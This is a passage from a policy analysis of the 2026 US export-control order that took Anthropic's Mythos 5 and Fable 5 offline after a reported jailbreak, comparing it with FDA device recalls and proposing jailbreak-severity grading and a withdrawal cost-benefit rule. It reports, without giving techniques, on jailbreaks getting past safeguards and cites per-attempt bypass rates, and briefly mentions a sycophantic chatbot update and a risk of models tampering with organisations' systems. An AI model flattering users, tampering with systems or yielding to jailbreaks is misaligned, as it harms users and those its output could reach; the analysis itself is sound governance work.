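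The jailbreak also doesn't fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That version had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied instead on choosing who could use it. A separate worry about Chinese access would explain its inclusion better. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic told Semafor, which published Albergotti's story, that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. Alternatively, the Commerce Department may have treated two products with the same underlying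 model as one item.

The Commerce Department has explained little about the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, and a spokesperson declined to comment on it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

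### How a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

The letter told Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. The letter also threatened civil and criminal penalties. Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule covered, for example, a French engineer working in California on a temporary visa. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that it could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

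The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans in the United States. But Anthropic did not know its users' nationality, and serving even one foreigner by mistake could have broken the law. A company with verified records of its users might have kept part of the service running. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to semiconductor companies about particular customers in China, and does not publish them. Bloomberg obtained and published the Anthropic letter on June 16.

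Lawyers have raised several doubts about whether the power extends this far. The first is whether remote use of a model counts as an "export". A Fable 5 user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on the servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

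Commerce could reply that access does hand over some of the technology, because rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because BIS has said that merely potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The rules on foreigners inside the United States also exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

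The regulation Lutnick cited raises another doubt. Section 744.22 of the export rules lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied it to every foreigner in the world. Lutnick also cited a 2018 law on interim controls for emerging technologies, and four members of the House asked him whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the law requires. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not need one.

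Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### The terms of return

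Mythos 5 came back first, even though it was the version with fewer safeguards. In a letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 was now restricted rather than fully withdrawn, while Fable 5 stayed offline.

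*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the talks, and that Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

Anthropic's technical response was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic says it will try to reduce these errors.

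The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new one. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, it complicates the government's case, because the center that Kessler named as the department's assessor thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had set off the order. The center may still have considered one gap in a strong system serious enough to close.

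In a second letter, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls. As Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- early government access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release
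- quick notice to the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Only the classifier directly addresses the reported flaw. Most of the other commitments concern future models or the company's relations with the government. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. He did not say what had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier alone would have been enough. According to Spencer Fane, the June 30 letter also lets Commerce restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its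 commitments, whose full terms are not public.

### Compared with a mandatory device recall

The table compares the order to Anthropic with the procedure FDA follows when it orders a recall that the manufacturer does not want.

| | Mandatory device recall | Order of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hazard standard | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, under the regulation cited; no explanation of how the models met it |
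| Written evidence | FDA states the grounds for its finding in the order | No reasons in the letter; verbal evidence only, according to Anthropic |
| Hearing | An informal hearing within ten days of the order | None in the public record; Anthropic could apply for a license |
| Published conditions for ending it | FDA regulations say when the agency may end an order | None; the letter applied "until further notice" |

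The two hazard standards differ in substance. FDA assesses how likely a device is to hurt people, which is close to what Anthropic and the government were arguing about. The export rule covers who might obtain a technology and for what purpose. Anthropic could have proved that the jailbreak was trivial and still not have met the legal test, because a foreign intelligence service might want even a perfectly safeguarded model.

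The four House members, two Democrats and two Republicans, asked for most of the missing information in a letter dated June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it, and the name of whoever would make that decision. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued. They offered to hold the discussion in a classified meeting if necessary.

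### The case for speed and secrecy

If the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks said, waiting would have been reckless, because attackers who learned of it could have used it within hours and a proper fix was weeks away. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing and had an obvious commercial interest in keeping its new product on sale, so officials had reason not to defer to its judgement. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argues more generally in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that the referee should not come from one of the teams.

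A hosted model is also easier to switch back on than a recalled device is to replace, so a mistaken shutdown does less lasting damage. Even so, security teams lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the ban. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

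Some secrecy was justified, because a public description of the technique would have taught it to attackers, and evidence about a suspected Chinese group might have exposed intelligence sources. But neither reason required the government to hide how serious a hazard had to be to justify an order, or the conditions for lifting this one. These reasons also don't explain why Anthropic had to guess at the government's objection, since it had already seen what it believed to be Amazon's report.

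A regulator can act quickly and still hold a hearing. The FDA can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a dangerous device immediately, and it can hear the manufacturer's objections afterwards. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which would have been long enough for a hearing on the same schedule.

### How others reacted

Many critics accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model but objected to how it had done so. Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have such a power, with safeguards against arbitrary or political decisions. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the problem because they kept the models from allies who were supposed to be using them for defence. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the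 House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

Others suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by writing that events kept proving him right to have thrown Anthropic out. The order also did not cover OpenAI's models. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, but that doesn't settle the question Anthropic raised, which was whether weaker models could do what Amazon had demonstrated. A consistent rule would have to be based either on a model's overall ability or only on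 what a particular jailbreak unlocks.

Some blamed Anthropic for the order. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said Amodei's "fear mongering" had brought it on, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The debate abroad was about dependence on foreign technology. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a nation that relies on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The order was meant to keep a dangerous capability from adversaries, but Anthropic already barred users in China, so much of the disruption fell on allies and Americans.

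The order also affected the next release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government, but Spencer Fane argues that the threat of another letter makes the scheme compulsory in practice. Kessler seemed to regard the threat as useful, telling the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers who fear a sudden shutdown may instead tell the government less about what their models can do.

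## Deciding when a fault justifies withdrawal

To judge how dangerous a device fault is, FDA conducts a health hazard evaluation based on six factors listed in 21 CFR 7.41. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* expands each factor into questions for a committee of the agency's specialists. A lawyer quoted by the trade magazine MD+DI (2008) said that manufacturers have to use the same evaluation to decide whether a recall is necessary.

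### FDA's six factors

1. Injuries so far: which deaths, illnesses or injuries have occurred, what evidence connects them to the product, and whether people were misusing it.
2. Existing conditions: whether a patient's other illnesses could make the harm more likely or hide it.
3. People exposed: who uses the product and how often, which groups are at greatest risk, and whether closer monitoring could catch the problem before it hurts them.
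4. Seriousness: how bad the harm would be, from annoying complaints to death.
5. Likelihood: how often harm has occurred, compared with how much people use the product. If nobody has been hurt yet, the committee estimates the likelihood for each group.
6. Consequences: the immediate and long-term effects, and whether patients have other treatments available.

The Philips recall, which FDA graded Class I, shows how the answers add up. FDA had reports of injuries and deaths. The patients were more vulnerable than most people, since they were wearing monitors because their doctors suspected a heart problem, and a missed ventricular tachycardia can kill. Doctors had no easy way to notice the fault, a factor the committee's worksheet covers in a separate question. Closer monitoring offered little protection because the monitoring itself had failed.

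On the worksheet, the committee marks the worst expected harm and its probability, which can be "every time", "reasonable probability", "remote", "unlikely" or "unknown". Together these determine the class. A serious harm, for example, makes the recall Class I if its probability is reasonable and Class II if it is remote. The committee normally has two working days, and it must reassess at least every two weeks while new data keep coming in. It can also reuse an earlier evaluation of a similar fault, but no such evaluation exists for a new kind of AI fault.

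In its guidance on mandatory recalls, FDA defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not. The definition does not specify whether this is the chance that a particular patient is harmed or the chance that anyone is. Suppose a fault gives each of 20,000 patients a one in 10,000 chance of dying. Each patient will almost certainly survive, but the chance of at least one death is about 86%. With 500 million users, a risk of one in 100 million per user makes at least one death almost certain. If FDA's definition referred to the chance of any death at all, nearly every potentially fatal fault in a popular chatbot would be Class I, and the grade would no longer help set priorities.

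The classes also don't distinguish between one death and many. A remote chance of killing one patient and a remote chance of killing a million people would both be Class II. This rarely matters for devices, but it would be a serious flaw in a scale for AI models. Most of FDA's questions concern the people who use a product or are treated with it, but with a jailbreak, the user may be the attacker, and the victims may never have used the model.

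### Why the class does not decide the remedy

The FDA's manual states that recall strategies are "not necessarily dependent on the recall classification". When choosing one, officials consider the hazard and practical matters such as how easily users can identify the product and notice the defect, how much of the product is still unused, and whether patients would lose an essential product.

FDA uses a separate sheet, the market assessment, to ask whether removing the product would seriously disrupt treatment. The instructions say that the answer should not affect the hazard evaluation, so a ventilator fault that can kill is Class I even if hospitals have no replacement. The lack of a replacement may still be a good reason to leave the ventilators in use with a warning.

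The recall of the silicone breathing tube described earlier roughly followed this pattern. FDA graded the recall Class I in September 2022, according to GAO. The manufacturer had sent customers updated advice on what to do if the airway became blocked, but did not tell them to stop using the tubes until almost two years later. The Class I grade did not rule out this milder remedy, though it may have been a mistake given the number of complaints by then.

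Separating how dangerous a fault is from how to fix it would be useful for AI models too. A developer could fix some very dangerous faults, such as a disabled filter, within minutes without taking the model offline. A less dangerous fault in the weights might require a rollback because nothing else would fix it.

### What developers' policies cover after release

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frontier AI developers' policies for dangerous models, as of December 2025. METR, a research organization, helped introduce such policies in 2023. Nine of the twelve, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight had conditions for halting development.

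Most of the policies are based on capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the danger.

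These rules are mainly useful before release. METR describes the halting conditions as applying when a dangerous capability emerges before the right safeguards are ready. Fable 5 was different because Anthropic knew what the model could do and had safeguards in place, but Amazon's researchers got past them. For a fault like that, a developer needs to know two things that a capability threshold doesn't specify: how badly a safeguard has to fail before the model must be withdrawn, and how long the model may stay in service while engineers work on a repair.

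The thresholds also cover only a few kinds of harm. OpenAI's policy tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so the sycophantic GPT-4o update would not have crossed any of its thresholds, but OpenAI still rolled the update back. Google DeepMind's policy comes closer to covering this kind of fault because it includes harmful manipulation.

Several companies have since published fuller policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concludes that the policies still have "weak teeth". Some lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

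In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Future of Life Institute has urged it to reverse the change. According to Anthropic (2026), the current version is 3.4, in effect since July 8. A promise to pause mainly concerns models that are not yet in use, so it would not necessarily have taken a deployed model offline, but it gave outsiders something to hold the company to. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, which shows that a company can pause without having promised to, though it is also free not to.

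Companies can move their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that a model tampers with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). At the time, its staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Like a recall class, the rating grades a hazard, and outsiders can't tell from it what Anthropic would do if the rating rose again.

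The US government's thresholds are even harder to examine. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to release it.

### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. On June 30 Anthropic proposed four criteria:

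- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- breadth: how many different attacks or targets it works for
- ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

In a fuller draft the next month, Anthropic turned the criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores each criterion, and the total score determines the level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they cannot lower it.

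The score depends on when the assessor calculates it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it before anyone knew of the flaw, the capability gain would have been large. As SecurityBrief UK explains, a model that finds it today gives an attacker nothing new, because ordinary scanners find it too.

This scale is more specific about attackers than the FDA's evaluation, since it separates the help a jailbreak gives from the skill needed to use it. But it covers only cyberattacks, so it would need new scoring rules for biological weapons and would not apply to faults such as sycophancy.

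Anthropic has an interest in making capability gain the deciding criterion. By its account, weaker models could do everything that Amazon had demonstrated, so the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably have scored zero. An official who believed that the technique opened up all the model's cyber abilities would have scored it near the top. The scale would have usefully shown what they disagreed about, but not who was right, so much will depend on who applies the criteria. Gleave, who co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complains in the article that developers already contest the severity of the jailbreaks that researchers report. He heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers.

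Anthropic says little about what should follow from a high score. On June 30, it promised to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Its example of such a jailbreak was one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic did not commit to withdrawing the model even in that case.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, had suggested a different set of criteria four days earlier:

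- universality: how many requests and subjects the jailbreak works for
- depth: whether it works only for a single answer or also in long conversations and autonomous tasks
- unlocks: how dangerous the resulting help is
- diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it

Depth is a useful addition because a model that carries out a long attack by itself is more dangerous than one that answers a single question. CNAS also lists responses from weakest to strongest: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with a verified identity, and cutting off public access. It recommends stronger responses to higher risks but does not specify what level of risk would justify each one.

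The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released the latest draft in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the draft grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so it keeps much of Anthropic's approach. It is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software vulnerabilities. Those teams don't shut down a system every time a vulnerability gets a high score, because they also consider what the system does and whether something else can protect it in the meantime.

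### A simple rule

To get from a hazard to a decision, a developer or regulator has to compare the harm that withdrawal would prevent with the benefit it would take away. A simple rule is to withdraw the model when

(r1 − r2) × H > B

r1 is the daily chance of serious harm with the current model, and r2 is the daily chance with the fallback. H is the size of the harm, and B is the benefit users lose each day. H and B must be in the same unit, such as dollars. If the harm happens several times a day, r1 and r2 can be the expected number of cases per day.

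The chance r2 is usually above zero, because the fallback may have faults of its own and, if there is no fallback, some users will turn to a rival's model. B is also a difference between two situations, so users lose very little if the fallback is nearly as good as the current model. A good fallback therefore makes it easier to justify withdrawing a faulty model.

For a model that security teams use, B includes the protection they lose if it is withdrawn. The Frontier Model Forum has advised its members to weigh this benefit. In the Fable 5 case, an expert quoted by Willison (2026) argued that nobody could remove the disputed ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Taking the model away from defenders could even raise r2, because attackers would find more unpatched weaknesses to exploit.

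### Three invented cases

All the numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Case | r1 | r2 | H | Harm avoided per day | B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | 3 cases a day | 1 case a day | $2 million per case | $4 million | $0.5 million | Roll back |
| Jailbreak that adds nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $0 | $10 million | Keep in service |
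| Jailbreak that helps with mass harm | 10 in a million | 1 in a million | $10 trillion | $90 million | $20 million | Withdraw |

In the flattering update, a chatbot with 100 million daily users begins to encourage bad decisions. Three people a day come to serious harm, compared with one under the previous version. Users slightly prefer the new version, by an amount worth half a cent each per day. Rolling back prevents $4 million of harm a day and costs users $500,000 a day in lost value, so it is clearly worthwhile.

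The answer changes if there is no earlier version to restore. Suppose each user values the chatbot at 50 cents a day. Shutting it down would cost users $50 million a day and prevent at most $6 million of harm. The developer should keep it running and look for another remedy, such as a new system prompt or a warning.

In the second case, a jailbreak lets a model help with cyberattacks, but weaker models that anyone can use give the same help. Attackers will switch to those models, so withdrawal prevents nothing. Even if the weaker models are slightly less helpful, withdrawal is not justified. If the jailbreak makes an attack 10% more likely, withdrawal prevents about $10,000 of harm a day but costs $10 million a day. It would be justified only if the jailbreak raised the daily chance of a billion-dollar attack by at least one percentage point. The developer should still patch the jailbreak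 if it can do so cheaply.

In the third case, a jailbreak gives a capable group real help in making a biological weapon that could kill a million people. At $10 million per life, the harm is $10 trillion. The extra risk is only nine in a million per day, or about 0.3% over a year, but the harm is large enough that withdrawal is still justified.

A developer should also apply the calculation to milder measures. Suppose it could block all biology questions at a cost to users of $1 million a day. If the block removed all the extra risk, the net gain would be $89 million a day, compared with $70 million for withdrawal. If it removed only half, the net gain would be $44 million and withdrawal would be better. The developer therefore has to test how well the block works against people who are trying to get around it.

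### Problems with the chances

The mass-harm case depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. Withdrawal is justified if the jailbreak adds more than two in a million to the daily chance of catastrophe. An expert who thinks it adds nine in a million will want the model withdrawn, while another who thinks it adds one in a million will want to keep it, and no available data can show which is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and still ends with a list of open questions about how to quantify such risks. iRhythm miscalculated a probability of injury even though device makers have a much easier task.

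Tests can measure part of the chain. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, which in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about half the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Neon. Even then, the attacker may not want or be able to carry out an attack, and the model's help may be wrong. The failure rate is useful for comparing safeguards, but it is several steps away from r1.

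Officials can act despite this uncertainty by working out how confident they would have to be in the worse estimate to justify withdrawal. Suppose they think the jailbreak adds either nine in a million to the risk or nothing. Each day of withdrawal would cost $20 million and prevent either $90 million of expected harm or none, so they should withdraw the model if they are more than 22% confident that the danger is real. About 1% confidence would be enough to justify blocking biology questions, if the block works. Officials can therefore reasonably restrict a model on weak evidence while testing continues, but they should demand better evidence before withdrawing it.

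Waiting for injuries would not supply that evidence. If the chance of a catastrophe is ten in a million per day, the chance of a full year without one is 99.6%, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the model is safe. Showing with 95% confidence that the daily chance is below two in a million would take about 1.5 million days without a catastrophe, which is more than 4,000 years.

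FDA's evaluation begins with any injuries that have already happened, which are useful evidence because device faults usually hurt a few people before they hurt many. For the worst AI harms, developers and regulators need triggers they can observe earlier. These could include a jailbreak that gives experts help they could not get elsewhere, a sharp rise in a safeguard's failure rate, or signs that someone is trying to use the model for an attack. Anthropic's criteria are a better basis for such triggers than its example of the most severe class, a jailbreak that is already wrecking power grids.

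### Marginal and absolute risk

The rule measures marginal risk, the extra danger from one model compared with whatever would replace it. Absolute risk is the total danger, however many other models contribute to it. A developer that considers only marginal risk can decide sensibly about its own model and still contribute to a bad outcome for everyone.

Suppose two companies' models have the same jailbreak, and an attacker needs only one of them. The daily chance of catastrophe is ten in a million while either model is available and one in a million if both are withdrawn. A company that withdraws its model alone costs its users $20 million a day and prevents no harm, because attackers will use the other model. If both companies withdraw their models, they prevent $90 million of expected harm a day at a cost of about $40 million. Each company can therefore follow the rule correctly and keep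 its model in service, even though both models should be withdrawn.

This is a practical problem because real safeguards differ in strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports tests of the cost of jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. If the weakest safeguards on the market set the baseline, a company with strong safeguards could dismiss many of its failures as adding no risk.

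The choice of baseline determines whether a rival's release can change how risky a model is judged to be. In the policies that METR compared, OpenAI measured biological risk against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured harm against a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases a dangerous model. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which becomes harder to show with every comparable model that reaches the market. METR's (2025) template for such policies, based mainly on the EU's code of practice, likewise drops a security duty for models weaker than an available open-weight model.

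A baseline should move when defences improve, and not merely because more models offer the same help. Moving it is reasonable for Log4Shell because defenders can scan for the flaw and have had years to repair it. But one model's help in making a biological weapon is no less dangerous because four others can give it too, and people have not become immune to such weapons.

To obtain 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer compares its device with one already on sale. But none of the six factors FDA weighs in a recall concerns whether a competitor's device has the same fault. FDA does consider alternative treatments, but if a heart monitor misses fatal rhythms, FDA does not grade the fault as less serious because another company's monitor misses them too.

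Some proposals would set an absolute standard for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls on the US government to define hazard levels for models and the safeguards each level requires, as it does for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under such a standard, a company could not defend a weak safeguard by pointing to a weaker one elsewhere.

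One objection to an absolute standard is that a ban on models that anyone can jailbreak would probably cover all of them, including new ones that are safer than those already in use. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

A standard could allow some risk, as the FDA does when it clears devices that sometimes fail. But if developers had to prove that the chance of catastrophe was below two in a million a day, none could, so the requirement would have much the same effect as a ban. A workable absolute standard would therefore have to specify safeguards that an examiner can test. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use. Two of the four models it tested held up, so a fairly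 demanding standard need not stop every release. However, a minimum based on current practice could be too low if safeguards are poor across the industry.

No standard for hosted models can remove the danger from open weights that people have already downloaded. If those copies can give an attacker the same help, withdrawing every hosted model would take a great deal from users and prevent little harm. The marginal comparison, which counts only the risk that hosted models add, gives the right answer in that case because nobody can withdraw the copies.

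## Who can order a withdrawal

The US government can force a manufacturer to recall a medical device, but it has not done so since 1992. The European Commission has had a comparable power over general-purpose AI models since August 2026 and has not publicly used it. The United States has no law designed for withdrawing AI models, and in June 2026 the government used export controls instead.

### How a device recall starts

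According to GAO, a US device recall can start in four ways:

1. The manufacturer identifies a problem and begins the recall itself.
2. FDA tells the manufacturer that a device breaks the law, and the manufacturer then recalls it.
3. FDA formally requests a recall because the device could injure people or grossly deceive them, the manufacturer has not acted, and the public needs protection. The manufacturer can still refuse.
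4. FDA orders a recall.

Only the last of these is mandatory. All 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 were voluntary, and just one followed a formal request. In that case, FDA inspectors found that a manufacturer was selling diagnostic devices the agency had never approved. FDA asked for their removal in a warning letter in November 2022 and sent the formal request in August 2023. The company began the recall later that month.

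A mandatory recall has these steps:

1. FDA finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death.
2. It orders the manufacturer to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell health professionals and facilities to stop using it.
3. The manufacturer gets the chance of a hearing.
4. FDA either changes the order to require a recall or cancels it.

The manufacturer does not have to collect devices already sold until it has had a chance to object. FDA has completed this process for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

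FDA can also change a manufacturer's plan for carrying out a mandatory recall, but it can only recommend changes to a voluntary one. Officials told GAO about a manufacturer that wanted to change a device's instructions when FDA thought the device should be removed. The company gave in after emails and several teleconferences. In other cases, FDA wanted companies to contact patients, but the companies thought telling health care providers was enough, and FDA could only encourage them to do more. FDA could make such a recall mandatory, but officials said that doing so takes a lot of time and staff.

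### Whether the unused power matters

Companies may act voluntarily because they know FDA can force them to. In *Recalls*, a post on an FDA law blog, Newberger, Mullen and Walsh (2025) say that in their experience manufacturers usually reach an agreement with the agency. They add that FDA has leverage because it can issue its own press release about a dangerous device. The iRhythm recall began 20 days after an FDA inspection ended, which also suggests that companies respond to pressure.

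But the threat of a mandatory recall cannot explain most voluntary recalls. FDA can order a recall only if the hazard meets what is essentially the Class I standard, and only 350 of the 3,934 recalls (9%) were Class I. In the other 91%, manufacturers acted even though the hazard was apparently too small for FDA to order a recall. They may have feared lawsuits, an injunction or the loss of their customers' trust, or they may have wanted to fix the device.

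The other explanation is that FDA depends on manufacturers to report faults and correct them. The 2021 recall of Philips breathing machines supports this. The machines, which many people used for sleep apnea, contained foam that could break down and release toxic material into the lungs. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that FDA had received hundreds of complaints over many years without ordering a recall. Philips had received thousands more before it began the recall and had not passed them on to FDA.

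FDA has said it acted as soon as it learned of safety concerns. Philips says the foam caused "no appreciable harm", and it paid more than $1 billion to settle lawsuits without admitting fault. Since 2021, FDA has received over 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines, though such reports do not establish that the machines caused the deaths.

For years, the decision to recall the machines effectively rested with Philips. If FDA's account is right, its power to order a recall was of little use because the agency did not recognise the hazard. If the account is wrong, FDA had enough evidence but waited for Philips anyway. Once the recall began, some patients did not hear about it for months or longer, so they kept using the machines.

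Each explanation is probably true of some cases. A manufacturer that knows FDA has found a lethal fault has little to gain by refusing a recall. FDA has much less influence when the company has most of the evidence, or when the two disagree about how to carry out the recall. GAO recommended that the health department consider whether FDA needs more power over voluntary recalls, and the department said it would. Officials warned that new powers would be of limited use without the staff to use them, as they already skip checks on whether customers have received and followed recall notices.

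To withdraw AI models, a government therefore needs people who can examine the evidence as well as the legal power to act on it. Checking a developer's compliance should be easier than with a medical device, at least for a complete withdrawal, because anyone with an account can see whether a hosted model is still available.

### The European Union's power

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest existing power to withdraw a general-purpose model. As the European Commission's *Article 93* sets out, the Commission may request that a provider, the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market:

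- comply with its basic obligations
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The Act defines the withdrawal of an AI system as stopping it from reaching the market, and a recall as taking back or disabling systems that customers already have. It has no separate definitions for models. The difference between withdrawal and recall matters little for a hosted model because the developer can end new and existing access together.

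The Commission can fine a company that fails to comply, even though the article uses the word "request". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. EU courts can review a fine.

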